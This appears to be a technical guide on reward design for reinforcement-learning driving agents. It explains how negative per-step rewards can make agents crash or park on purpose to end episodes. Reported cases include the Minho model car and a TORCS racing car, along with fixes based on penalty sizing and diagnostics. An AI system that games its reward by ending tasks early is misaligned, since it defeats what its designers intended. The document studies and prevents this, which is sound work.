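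The trained agents show no sign of exploiting this in the published results. The best agent had about 0.05 collisions per kilometre in one test town and none in the other, and most failed drives ended in the wrong lane or off the road. However, for each agent, Khanzada and Kwon tested the saved version with the highest success rate, and broke ties in favour of fewer collisions. This would have excluded a version that had learned to crash.

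Two missing details limit the calculation. The table of training settings omits the discount factor, γ. Crashing at once beats standing still if γ is above about 0.987, as with the common choice of 0.99, but standing still is better at lower values. The reward equation also omits the unit for progress, which matters most for a mediocre driver. Suppose a car travels the 100 metres at the target speed, always 1 metre off the path. Its return is 1,180 if progress is in metres, so it should keep driving, but −3,770 if progress is a fraction of the route, in which case it should crash.

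#### SceneFactory

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that rebuilds recorded road layouts and trains up to 16 cars in each. The agent makes 30 decisions per second, γ is 0.99, and an episode lasts at most 1,500 steps.

Four events end a car's episode: reaching the goal (+45), hitting another vehicle (−6), falling, tipping over or drifting more than 100 metres from the start (−10), and touching a road edge (−20). At each step, the car gains 2 points per metre of progress and up to 0.08 for good lane position. It loses 0.5 if it is off the road and 0.05 if it is driving below 1 metre per second.

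Two further penalties apply when the car is on course to hit a vehicle or a road edge. The paper gives their limits as 0.35 and 0.40, but the formulas never exceed 0.20 and 0.14.

A stationary car can therefore lose up to 0.89 per step, or 89 points over an endless discounted drive. Every penalty for ending the episode is smaller than 89 points, so the quick check from the previous section does not rule out early crashes, and the designer has to look at individual states. The table leaves out the two penalties for being on course to hit something.

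| What the car does | Reward per step | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Drives 100 m at 10 metres per second and arrives | 0.75 | about 73 |
| Stands still, well placed in its lane | 0.03 | about 3 |
| Hits another vehicle at once | – | −6 |
| Touches a road edge at once | – | −20 |
| Stands still off the road | −0.55 | about −55 |

In its lane, the car gains nothing by crashing. Off the road, it loses as much reward in 11 steps, about a third of a second, as it would in a collision. Returning to the lane is still better than crashing if the car can do so within about 3.4 seconds and then complete a drive like the one in the first row.

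Zhu and colleagues report that the road data label some parking-lot entrances as road edges, and that some recorded trips cross these edges. A car that starts inside such a parking lot cannot reach its goal without touching the edge, which subtracts 20 points and ends the episode. If the map has no driving lane nearby, the car also receives the off-road penalty for as long as it waits. Touching the edge immediately then scores higher than waiting, and hitting another vehicle scores higher still. Even a perfect driver would therefore get its highest return by ending the episode early.

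Zhu and colleagues describe these trips as a source of contradictory training signals and filter out the worst cases. In tests on new road layouts, 80.1% of cars reached their goals and 4.6% collided, so the policy had not learned a general habit of crashing. These averages do not show what it learned in the mislabelled parking lots.

### What an incomplete description leaves open

Only one of the ten papers, by Liang and colleagues, fully describes its task. Knox and colleagues relied on correspondence for the other nine, and they learned from a reply that an episode ends when Chen's agent leaves its lane. A reader with only the paper could have calculated the penalty for a collision, but would not have known that the agent could end the episode for a 1-point penalty by leaving its lane.

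Each omission prevents a different part of the check:

- Without the discount factor, a reader can compare only undiscounted returns, and the order may differ in training.
- Without the stopping rules, it is impossible to identify the cheapest ending.
- Without the step length or the time limit, a penalty per step does not give a total. The first author of one paper no longer knew the step length or the length of the route, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second and 1 km.
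- Without the treatment of time limits, the cost of standing still is uncertain. For Chen's agent it is about 29 points if the learner counts the limit as a termination, and 40 if it counts the losses that would have followed.

In such cases a reader can still calculate a range for each return, as with the two possible units of progress in the CARLA study, and check whether the order of the returns changes within it.

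### Why published rewards rarely fail outright

Knox and colleagues found no "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the driving literature. They suggest that trial and error may have removed them before publication. A team that sees its car crash to end the episode changes the weights and trains again, and the paper presents only the final version. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. *SceneFactory* mentions "extensive iteration" over its reward weights, and *Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning with Expert Demonstrations for Urban Autonomous Driving* reports that its reward was chosen "after some trials".

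If this explanation is right, published papers give little evidence of how often agents learn to crash during development. The explanation is a conjecture, since nobody has counted the discarded versions.

Milder loopholes remain. One racing agent kept to the middle of the track even when another line was faster, because its reward favoured the centre. To find such cases, Knox and colleagues suggest editing a recorded drive just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably encourages that behaviour.

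Tuning by trial and error also fits the weights to one set of conditions. Knox and colleagues warn that the final training run is probably longer than the trial runs, and that other teams may reuse the reward in untested conditions. Chen's collision penalty of 10 deters crashing only because the agent also earns points for speed. If another team removed the speed reward and kept the other terms, a perfect 25-second drive would score −25 and an immediate crash about −11.

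## Recognise the behaviour in training and find its cause

The most direct account of a driving agent that learned to crash comes from a robotics laboratory at the University of Minho. Fernandes and colleagues trained a model car in the Gazebo simulator to drive the track of the Portuguese National Robotics Championship, but ran out of time before they could test the physical car.

A neural network sets the steering angle and rear-wheel speed of a simulated car from camera images of the road, which are cropped and converted to pure black and white. The network is trained with PPO, with γ = 0.99. At first the reward had no term for speed. The car lost points in proportion to its distance from the lane centre. If it left the track or entered a wrong section of it, it lost 10 points and the episode ended. The trained policy crashed the car as quickly as possible, because ending the episode early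 lost fewer points than continuing to drive off-centre.

Fernandes and colleagues then added a reward for speed. The car later learned to drive a simplified track and completed five test episodes of 2,048 steps each without crashing.

They describe the crashing in one sentence and don't report how long the training took, how soon the car crashed, what return it earned or whether the result recurred in a second run. The published learning curves all start from previously trained policies, so none covers the crashing phase. They also report no comparison in which only the speed reward changes.

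The published numbers still allow a rough check. With a collision penalty of 10 and γ = 0.99, crashing has a higher return than driving on once the car loses more than 0.1 points per step on average. If the program subtracts the unweighted distance from the lane centre in metres, this threshold is an average of 10 centimetres, which an untrained policy could easily exceed.

Other first-hand reports are scarce. Farama Foundation warns of the incentive in its highway-env documentation but describes no agent that acted on it. A ring-road traffic project, covered in the section on per-step rewards, dealt with the same incentive. If teams usually correct such failures before publication, as Knox and colleagues suggest, few would be reported. The Minho case shows that a driving agent can learn to crash to end an episode, but nobody knows how often this happens.

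*TORCS Corkscrew Challenge*, an undated project report by choeyunbeom, describes a related case in a racing simulator. The car lost 200 points for crashing, plus a tenth of a point for every metre it had covered, so a crash at 2,400 metres carried a penalty of 440 points. If the car stayed below 1 km/h for three seconds, the episode ended with a penalty of only 10. The car learned to drive normally for one or two kilometres, then stop before a difficult section and wait for the episode to end, because stopping carried a smaller penalty than crashing.

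### Signs in the training logs

The clearest warning is a return that rises while episodes get shorter. In the minimal example at the start, where the car loses 1 point per step and 10 for a collision, a crash after 40 steps scores −50 and a crash after 2 steps scores −12. Someone who watches only the return will think training is going well.

Episodes can also get shorter because the car is improving, since a car penalised for each step should learn to arrive sooner. The log should therefore record why each episode ended. If a car crashes only because it lacks skill, its episodes usually get longer as it learns to stay on the road.

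Several further signs point to crashing as a way out:

- **The average return levels off just below zero minus the collision penalty.** In the Minho set-up that would be about −10. A clumsy driver that stays on the road for a while before it crashes usually scores well below this.
- **Collisions cluster soon after the start.** The designer can script the fastest possible crash from each starting position and compare the times. Starting positions should vary, because a hard first bend also produces early collisions.
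- **The car steers towards the nearest edge or obstacle.** If it turns left when it starts on the left of the road and right when it starts on the right, poor steering is an unlikely explanation. Speeding up before the impact points the same way.
- **One type of ending displaces the others.** The type that takes over is usually the cheapest one available.

The ending with the smallest penalty is not always obvious. In *From Imitation to Exploration*, the penalty for a collision is 1 point plus the car's speed in metres per second, compared with 10 points for a timeout and at least 20 for leaving the lane. A collision at walking pace therefore has the smallest penalty of the three. If the log combined all failures in one category, a shift towards low-speed collisions would not be visible.

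By logging every episode's distance, speed, length and reason for ending, choeyunbeom discovered that the car was parking. It had looked too cautious, but 62% of episodes ended because it was stationary, and average episode length had fallen by 40%. choeyunbeom then ended each episode as soon as speed fell below 20 km/h. The share of endings due to stopping dropped to 18%, and average speed rose from 45 to 82 km/h, although the penalty for stopping was still only 10 points. The revised reward also included points for speed and for each step survived, which may explain part of the improvement.

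If collisions do not end the episode, the same kind of early experience can produce a car that freezes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* explains that a car driving at random is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal. Value estimates can then become too low, and training makes actions such as accelerating less likely. The cars learn to stay on the road but stop heading for their goals. Their episodes are long, so a check for short episodes would miss the problem.

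### Tests that separate crashing to escape from poor skill

Designers can rarely tell from logs alone why an agent crashes. The table lists the expected results of four tests, based on the reward arithmetic. A single training run may differ.

| Test | The car lacks skill | Crashing is the highest-scoring policy | Driving scores higher, but the agent has not learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score scripted drives | Competent driving scores highest | Crashing scores highest | Competent driving scores highest |
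| Raise the collision penalty past break-even and retrain | Early collisions continue until skill improves | Early collisions become rarer | Early collisions become rarer |
| Remove the step penalty and retrain | Early collisions continue until skill improves | Early collisions become rarer | Early collisions become rarer |
| Retrain from a competent policy | The car keeps driving | The car drifts back to crashing | The car keeps driving |

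**Scoring scripted drives** should come first because it needs no training. The designer compares the discounted returns of the scripted drives from the pre-training check with the trained agent's return. These drives include a parked car because standing still may score higher than both driving and crashing. In that case, a higher collision penalty would make the agent park instead of crash.

**Raising the collision penalty** works as a test only if the new penalty exceeds the break-even value for an untrained driver. In the earlier lane-keeping example, that value is 50 points for the beginner, compared with 2 for the skilled driver. Training should restart from scratch, since a policy that has settled on crashing collects almost no experience of anything else.

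A very large penalty can spoil this test by making learning unstable. In *Longer-term model results*, part of an online tutorial on the CARLA simulator, the car gained 1 point for each frame above 50 km/h, lost 1 for each slower frame and lost 200 for a collision. The learner's value estimates and its error grew out of control, which the tutorial attributes mainly to the size of the crash penalty. At γ = 0.99, the break-even penalty for a car that never exceeded 50 km/h is 100, so the tutorial's penalty was only twice that. If the estimates grow like this, continued crashing doesn't show whether the car lacks skill.

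**Removing the step penalty** removes the losses that the car could avoid by crashing. With discounting, delaying a collision then raises its return. The car may stand still, which is useless as a driving policy but informative as a test. If it still hits the wall as early as before, the step penalty was probably not the cause.

**Retraining from a competent policy** takes the most work because someone has to provide that policy. The new run also needs value estimates that match the policy. If those estimates are randomly initialised, the first updates may damage good driving for reasons unrelated to the reward.

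Each retraining test needs several runs with different random seeds, since one run can fail by chance.

### Three causes with different remedies

Once the tests suggest that negative per-step rewards are behind the crashes, the designer still has to find out why the agent crashes. Crashing may be the highest-scoring policy. If so, better training makes the problem worse, and the designer has to change the rewards, the discount factor or the consequences of a collision.

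Alternatively, good driving may score higher, but the learner may not have found it yet. Better training can help in this case.

Finally, the code may record episode endings incorrectly, so that the agent learns from wrong data. *Formula RL* (2021) trained a racing car with two treatments of the time limit, and the average reward peaked higher when the learner kept counting expected future reward at the limit than when it treated the limit as a final ending. A quick check is to print a few stored steps for each type of ending and compare them with a recording of the drive. The section on programming episode endings covers these errors.

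### Why a poor driver can be drawn to crashing

A learning algorithm such as PPO compares each action with what the current policy usually achieves from the same state. The difference is called the *advantage*. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable. A collision costs P and has no future reward after it, so

advantage of crashing = −P − (value of the state under the current policy)

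This formula does not include the state's value under the *best* policy. The learner has never driven that well, so it has no access to that value.

The earlier lane-keeping example, with γ = 0.99 and a collision penalty of 10, shows the effect. The values below apply if the car would otherwise stay on the road forever.

| Average loss per step | Value of driving on | Advantage of crashing |
|---|---|---|
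| 0.5 (beginner) | −50 | +40 |
| 0.2 | −20 | +10 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.02 (skilled) | −2 | −8 |

Crashing scores 40 points better than carrying on for the beginner, so training makes it more likely, but it scores 8 points worse for the skilled driver. The car therefore has to get its losses below 0.1 per step before crashing becomes a habit.

Real beginners also crash by accident. If the beginner has a 2% chance of crashing at each step, the value of driving on is about −23, and the advantage of crashing deliberately shrinks to about 13 points. The advantage stays positive because accidental crashes change its size but not the penalty at which it reaches zero.

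Once crashing becomes common, it is hard to unlearn, because episodes last only a few steps and the car hardly ever practises the driving that would lower its losses. Exploration may also fade. In the Minho program, training adjusts how much random variation the agent adds to its steering and speed. This variation shrinks as the policy settles, so it could shrink even if the agent has settled on crashing.

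The Minho car was probably caught in this way. Fernandes and colleagues say the speed reward also prevents another poor solution, in which the car moves to the lane centre and stays there. Under the original reward, a car parked exactly on the centre loses nothing. If it could get there while losing fewer than 10 points, parking scored higher than crashing, and so did careful driving. In that case, crashing was only the best policy the agent had found. The scripted drives would have confirmed this, but the report includes none.

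The parking car in the racing simulator fits the same comparison. After the change in crash penalties, it got through the difficult section at 2,400 metres in about 35% of attempts. It lost 440 points for a failed attempt and 10 for parking. Ignoring discounting, an attempt was better than parking only if success earned more than about 790 further points. If the car had succeeded more often, the same rewards would have favoured driving on.

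#### A pendulum with a false optimum

The pendulum in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* shows how such a trap forms. At each step, the controller multiplies the pendulum's angle from upright by a number, θ, and applies the result as a turning force. The cost per step is the square of the angle plus the square of the force, and each setting of θ gets its average cost over ten starting angles. Because θ is the only adjustable number, the paper can plot every setting. The plots contain false optima, which are settings that beat all similar ones but are not the best overall.

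The best setting is about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum gently back towards upright. Without early endings, there is a false optimum near 0, where the controller does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Ending the episode when the angle exceeds 2 radians (about 115 degrees) removes that optimum, because the episode stops before the pendulum can hang down. But it creates a new one at 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum the way it is already falling, so the episode ends quickly and the penalties stop.

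A learner reaches one optimum or the other depending on which side of the ridge between them it starts. According to the study, earlier work underemphasised the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards. The study's plots illustrate the mechanism but do not show how often it traps a driving agent, because they involve no cars and a driving network has far more than one adjustable number.

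#### An agent that died quickly despite a large penalty

A large penalty does not guarantee that training will avoid early deaths. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird collects points while a coyote chases it. One version received a penalty whenever it lost a life on the first level. The penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best return an agent could earn, so dying could never be worthwhile. Even so, the agent got stuck at random times with a policy that made it die quickly.

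The arithmetic shows that dying isn't the highest-scoring policy here, but it doesn't identify the cause of the behaviour. Unlike the Minho task, the game also rewards the player for carrying on. In a similar experiment with the game Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced recurring mistakes to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid a forbidden area, it stopped encountering the penalty, forgot to avoid the area and had to learn again. They found this by switching learning off, which reduced the share of episodes in which the agent attempted the forbidden move from 1.2% to 0.3%. When they also removed the randomness from its choice of actions, it never attempted the move.

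The same check is easy to run on a driving agent. If a saved policy drives well with learning switched off but crashes keep returning during training, unstable learning is a more likely cause than the reward.

### Start from a better driver or an easier road

When good driving scores higher than crashing but the agent has not learned it, the designer can start training from a better policy. One way to get one is *imitation learning*, in which the network first learns to copy recorded expert driving. The starting policy has to be good enough that crashing has a negative advantage, which in the lane-keeping example means an average loss below 0.1 per step.

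Driving researchers have used expert data for broader reasons. Arora's thesis (2020) explored adding expert demonstrations to Q-learning, another common algorithm, in simulated city driving. Arora notes that Q-learning tends to be unstable and to settle on inferior policies. *CIRL* (2018) also combined imitation with reinforcement learning, but its reward grows with speed, so a moving car normally has no ongoing penalty to avoid by crashing. Neither project tested whether imitation stops agents from crashing to end an episode.

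Imitating an expert is a limited safeguard. Saunders and colleagues point out that a copied policy can still differ from the expert's in dangerous ways, and that later reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour. If crashing is the highest-scoring policy, continued training should eventually lead to it, even if the agent starts from a policy copied from an expert.

Easier roads serve the same purpose without expert data. An untrained car loses less reward on a wide, straight road than on a winding one, and it sometimes reaches the end of a short route by luck. In the running example with an arrival reward of 10 and a collision penalty of 5, crashing scores higher than arriving only when the destination is at least 138 steps away. Training could therefore start with 50-step routes and lengthen them gradually. At 138 steps, even a perfect driver would have an incentive to crash,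 so the designer would have to correct the reward before routes reach that length.

Skill learned on an easy road may also fail to carry over to a harder one. Fernandes and colleagues moved their trained car from the simplified track to the full one, which has pedestrian crossings and parking spaces. Training there did not converge, and they stopped it. They attribute the failure to the extra painted lines, which the program could not distinguish from lane markings.

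A third option is to shorten the period over which the agent counts rewards. The false optima in the pendulum plots are less pronounced when episodes are short, and the study suggests that training may benefit from lengthening the horizon gradually. It cites OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 and whose developers raised γ during training. With a collision penalty of 10 and γ = 0.9, crashing scores better than driving only if the car loses more than 1 point per step, so a beginner that loses 0.5 points per step already does better by driving. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1 points. The designer should therefore raise γ only as fast as the car's losses fall.

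Later training can undo whichever start the designer chooses. In choeyunbeom's project, a separate agent trained with PPO had reached 1,400 metres. After 100 more episodes with a larger reward for speed, it reached at most 400 metres and drove into walls at full speed. According to the report, the causes were the reward and too high a learning rate. The safeguards for the next attempt included saving the policy every 100 episodes and returning to an earlier version if average distance fell by more than 20%. Distance is a better trigger than return because a car's return may rise as it learns to crash early.

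## Set the size of the collision penalty

A collision penalty removes the incentive to crash early if it exceeds the discounted loss the agent could still incur by driving on. This has to hold in every state from which the car can hit something, so the penalty must exceed the largest such loss in any of those states.

Two formulas give a suitable penalty without a separate estimate for each state. The first is the quick check from the pre-training procedure, which covers a drive of any length if γ is below 1. With c_max as the largest net loss in one step, it requires

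P > c_max/(1 − γ)

If every drive ends within T more steps, a smaller penalty will do:

P > c_max(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or c_max × T when γ = 1

With c_max = 0.1 and T = 200, the minimum penalties are:

| Discount factor γ | Drive of any length | At most 200 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 18.1 |
| 1 | none is large enough | 20 |

The second formula matters most when γ is close to 1, but it holds only if the drive itself ends after T steps. If a time limit truncates the episode, later losses still count, so the first formula applies.

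### Allow for crashes that begin before the impact

Both formulas compare driving on with crashing at the next step. But at high speed, a crash becomes unavoidable some time before the impact. Until the impact, the agent may lose nothing or even gain reward, and discounting shrinks the penalty over the delay.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove how large the penalty must be in this case. They give the example of a car too close to a pedestrian to stop, and call its state irrecoverable. They assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a failure within H steps, and they treat the failure as an absorbing state that costs C at every step from then on. The best policy then never takes an unsafe action if

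C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards for one step. The proof compares the best possible unsafe drive, which earns r_max for H steps and then loses C forever, with the worst possible safe drive, which earns r_min forever. A one-off collision penalty of C/(1 − γ) has the same effect as losing C at every step.

Suppose a car loses between 0 and 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99. With H = 0, the formula gives a penalty of 10. A car at 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop, which is 20 steps of 100 milliseconds, and with H = 20 the penalty rises to 12.2. If the car can also earn up to 0.5 per step for speed, the penalty rises to 23.4, because a reckless driver could collect that reward for 20 steps before the impact.

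*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under similar assumptions, there is always a finite collision penalty above which the optimal policy is the best of all safe policies. For a constant step penalty c, the paper's formula for the collision penalty reduces to cγ/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 99, the same as the break-even penalty calculated earlier for a collision step that also receives the step penalty.

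When rewards vary, the required penalty can be much larger than c_max/(1 − γ). In one of their examples, a simulated satellite loses up to 2 points per step, with γ = 0.6. The simple formula gives a penalty of 5, but their condition for guaranteed safety requires 136. At this discount factor, a penalty six steps away is discounted to less than 5% of its size.

A longer horizon does not always reduce the required penalty. In another example, a robot loses 1 point per unit of time on most of a shelf and gains 1 point per unit while falling off it. Their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 27 when the agent's planning horizon is a quarter of a time unit, 4.4 when it is one unit and 5.4 when it is ten. The penalty is high at the shortest horizon because the impact is too far away to matter much, and it rises again at the longest because more of the losses on the shelf count.

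#### What the theorems assume

Both proofs assume a world without randomness, a known limit on the time between losing control and failing, and an agent that finds the best policy. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves only approximate safety for algorithms that also reward the agent for varying its actions, but a larger penalty can make the safety guarantee as strict as the designer wants.

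Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes but did not test it. It works only if unsafe actions are clearly more likely to end in failure than safe ones.

A penalty is also a poor way to set an acceptable crash rate. Massiani and colleagues show this with a task that has one safe and one unsafe action. The best policy always fails when the penalty is below 10 and never fails when it is above 10. At exactly 10, every failure rate gives the same return, so the agent could learn any of them.

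*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a penalty for undiscounted tasks with random outcomes. The penalty is the difference between the largest and smallest step reward, multiplied by the longest expected time to any ending and divided by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. This measure is 1 in a task without randomness and falls towards 0 as outcomes become more random. In the paper's four-state example, the agent loses 1 point per step, an unsafe exit is one step away and the goal is two. The penalty has to exceed 2, which matches the break-even calculation.

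They present the formula as the exact minimum, but its result can be far too high. In the running example, with an arrival reward of 100 and no discounting, the formula gives a minimum penalty of 20,020, even though arriving is better than crashing with no penalty at all.

Their agent can also estimate the penalty during training. It records the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for each failure. In a small grid world with a lava square, this balanced failures and training time well. In a simulated robot task where collisions ended the episode, it greatly reduced collisions but also lowered the return. The method could help a designer who cannot calculate the losses in advance, though this study did not use it to train a car.

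### Recalculate after a change to the task

A collision penalty that once worked can become too small without anyone changing it. In the running example, with an arrival reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, the break-even penalty is 7.3, so a designer might choose 8.

**Longer routes.** The break-even penalty for a route of N steps is 10 − 20γᴺ. It rises above 8 at 230 steps, which is three seconds longer than the original drive. On a new map with routes longer than that, an agent with a collision penalty of 8 scores higher by crashing at the start.

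Suppose the designer doubles the weight on lane position, which raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.2 per step. On the original route, the break-even penalty rises from 7.3 to 16.0. It more than doubles because the arrival reward stays the same. Doubling every reward, including the collision penalty and the arrival reward, would not have changed the agent's preferences.

Changing the discount factor or the step length can have the same effect. As a safeguard, the training program can calculate the minimum penalty from the current settings and stop if the chosen penalty is smaller.

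### What a very large penalty costs

In theory, any penalty above the minimum works, so a designer might choose an enormous one. The drawbacks appear in training.

#### Unstable value estimates

The CARLA tutorial *Longer-term model results* cut the collision penalty from 200 points to 1 after the agent's value estimates grew uncontrollably. This seemed to stabilize the estimates, but the agent then lost no more points for a collision than for a single slow frame.

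At γ = 0.99, a car that needs 70 or more frames (about 4.7 seconds at the tutorial's 15 frames per second) to get above 50 km/h would score higher by crashing at once, even if it could stay above that speed forever once it got there. The developers do not report that the agent exploited this.

They also suggest dividing all the original rewards by 200, but did not try this. The collision penalty would then have been 1 and each frame worth 0.005. This would have kept the numbers small without making crashes more attractive.

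#### Clipping and normalisation

Some training programs clip rewards, replacing any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Saunders and colleagues used an algorithm that clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 for the game Space Invaders. They point out that no penalty could then exceed the total return. In the running example, clipping to this range would leave the step penalty at 0.1 but reduce a collision penalty of 12 to 1, far below break-even.

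Normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. This preserves their order if every reward is divided by the same number, but some programs then clip the result, which is most likely to shrink a rare, large collision penalty. The designer should therefore check the rewards the learner receives, not only those the simulator produces. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) clips its CARLA agent's ordinary step reward to between −10 and 10 but handles the collision penalty of 60 separately.

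#### Cars that refuse to move

A large penalty also lowers the expected return from driving for an agent that often crashes. Suppose the car in the running example either arrives or crashes halfway, while a parked car loses 0.1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99 and a collision penalty of 12, driving has a higher return than parking if at least 22% of drives succeed. With a penalty of 100, the agent needs a success rate of about 93%. An untrained agent is unlikely to reach that, so it learns to stay parked.

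The robots in experiments by Thomas and colleagues showed a milder form of this caution. With a larger penalty, they failed less often but took longer to learn the task. A designer should therefore choose a penalty only moderately above the calculated minimum. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

### Raise the penalty gradually, but check the early phase

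Some designers start with a weak collision penalty and strengthen it during training, as Knox and colleagues suggest, so that the agent learns to move before it learns to avoid collisions. But an untrained agent loses the most reward per step, so the break-even penalty is highest early in training, when the collision penalty is weakest.

In the earlier lane-keeping example, the beginner's break-even penalty is 50, so a final collision penalty of 60 is large enough. If the designer starts the penalty at a tenth of that, the beginner loses 6 points by crashing and 50 by driving on. The agent could learn to crash before the penalty rises above 50.

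Reducing the step penalties by the same factor avoids this. The beginner's break-even penalty then starts at 5, and a collision penalty of 6 is sufficient. *MILER* similarly starts its penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving low and raises them linearly over the first 2% of training. A car that stops before its goal also ends the episode, with no reward or penalty. As long as it can stop with little penalty, it has no reason to crash, even in the early phase. The remaining risk is that it learns to stand still, which the gradual increase is meant to prevent.

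In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) increase the penalties for collisions and road-edge contact during training while phasing out a reward for progress. The progress reward is strongest when the penalties are weakest, which helps offset the early incentive to crash. But the cars also lose reward at every step for missing their target speed, so the starting penalties still need checking.

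The simulator also ends an episode early, with a penalty, when a car's goal is behind it. The same check applies here, because a car can end its episode by turning away from the goal. The trained cars did not generally do this, since they succeeded in 96.3% of tests on recorded highway scenes.

*Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with no collision penalty. A penalty of zero is below break-even whenever continuing to drive loses reward, so it is safe only if the car cannot end the episode by hitting something. The paper describes its first phase as learning without obstacles, which would meet that condition.

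It also reports that changing the penalty later gives the learner noisy targets to fit, because the correct value of a state near an obstacle changes with the penalty. The study's remedy is to store good past drives and encourage the agent to repeat their actions.

### Rank every way an episode can end

A large collision penalty does not help if the car can end the episode in another way for a smaller penalty. The designer should list every ending, including leaving the lane, getting stuck and running out of time, and compare each penalty with the break-even value and with the other penalties. If the timeout penalty is larger than the collision penalty, a car that cannot move on may get a higher return by hitting something.

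Saleem and Kim set the reward to −60 for a collision, −10 for a timeout and 0 for getting stuck. They add no penalty for getting stuck because a stationary car has already been losing up to 1 point per step. They turn this loss off while the car waits at a red light, so that obeying the signal doesn't give the agent a reason to end the episode.

However, their list omits two cases. In the last training stage, an episode also ends after about a second off the road or in the opposite lane, and the published reward gives no final penalty for either. This is harmless as long as driving earns reward. A car that drives well in that stage gains about 2.6 points per step, and the trained agent reached its goal in all 20 test episodes on the longest routes. If another team replaced those rewards with penalties, the agent could avoid further penalties by leaving the road to end the episode, and it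 would receive no final penalty for doing so.

#### A stuck car in *From Imitation to Exploration*

The speed-dependent penalty in *From Imitation to Exploration* makes a collision at walking pace cost about 2.4 points, compared with 10 for a timeout. Whether a stuck car gains by crashing depends on the rest of the reward:

- **Reward while waiting.** The printed formula gives every car at least the reward for maximum speed at each step, even if it is stationary. A stuck car would then do better to wait. The formula probably contains a misprint, with "max" in place of "min". If so, a stationary car earns nothing for speed unless the program recognises a reason to stop, such as a traffic rule.
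- **Reward at the end.** The car receives a reward for the distance it has covered, whatever ends the episode. This does not favour a timeout over a collision.
- **Discounting.** A timeout far in the future counts for less. At γ = 0.99, the timeout penalty shrinks below 2.4 if the timeout is more than about 142 steps away.

With the likely correction to the formula, a car that has no chance of moving on gains about 7.6 points by crashing slowly shortly before the time limit, but with the formula as printed it gains nothing. The printed reward for leaving the lane has a similar problem, since it is described as a penalty but is positive. Taken literally, it would give the car at least 20 points for leaving.

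The study is a warning about how a reward ranks the ways an episode can end, but it doesn't report any agent crashing to escape the episode. A safety filter prevents the car from steering into stationary obstacles, which removes some opportunities to crash.

A reward function that ranks the possible endings of an episode correctly can still fail. When stopping loses the agent much less reward than crashing, as it did for the car that parked in the racing simulator, the agent also needs enough reward for driving on.

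### Penalties that depend on speed

A fixed collision penalty gives the car no reason to brake once a crash is unavoidable. If each further step loses reward, the car may get a higher total reward by hitting the obstacle sooner. A penalty that rises with speed gives the car a reason to slow down and makes the crashes that still happen less severe.

The drawback is that the gentlest crashes get the smallest penalty. With a penalty of 1 + v, where v is the speed in metres per second, an almost stationary car loses only about 1 point by crashing. At γ = 0.99, crashing then gives a higher return than continuing for any car that would otherwise lose more than 0.01 per step. A designer who tested only crashes at normal speed would miss this.

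The solution is to split the penalty into a fixed part and a part that depends on speed:

P(v) = P₀ + kv

The fixed part P₀ should exceed the break-even penalty on its own. The designer can then choose k to reflect how much worse a fast crash is than a slow one. The collision penalty in LeTS-Drive has the same form, but with the speed squared.

Other factors can lower the penalty in the same way. In *Reward-Driven Automated Curriculum Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), the collision penalty rises with both the car's speed and the number of surrounding vehicles. A slow collision on a nearly empty road therefore has the smallest penalty, which is the one to compare with break-even. The agent also receives a reward for surviving, which reduces or removes the incentive to end the episode.

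## Raise or rebuild the reward for each step

As an alternative to a larger collision penalty, a designer can increase the reward for continuing to drive, either by adding a constant to the reward for every step or by replacing the penalties with rewards that are never negative. Both changes can remove the incentive to crash, but they also affect how the agent ranks other behaviors, including reaching the destination and standing still.

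### Why a constant offset can change the best policy

Adding a *reward offset* b to every step of an episode that lasts T steps raises its return by

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or bT when γ = 1

A long episode therefore gains more than a short one. The table shows undiscounted returns for three offsets in the minimal example, where the car loses 1 point per step, loses 10 for a collision and needs 50 steps to arrive.

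| What the car does | No offset | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collides on the first step | −10 | −9.5 | −9 | −8.5 |
| Drives 20 steps, then collides | −30 | −19.5 | −9 | 1.5 |
| Drives all 50 steps and arrives | −50 | −25 | 0 | 25 |
| Stands still for 200 steps | −200 | −100 | 0 | 100 |

Arriving scores more than crashing immediately once the offset exceeds about 0.82. But too large an offset can encourage the car to stand still. At 1.5, it scores more by standing still for 200 steps than by arriving.

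In a task that never ends, the same offset adds b/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if every episode lasts a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does. An offset can change the ranking only when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts.

The formula can also be written as

b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × b/(1 − γ)

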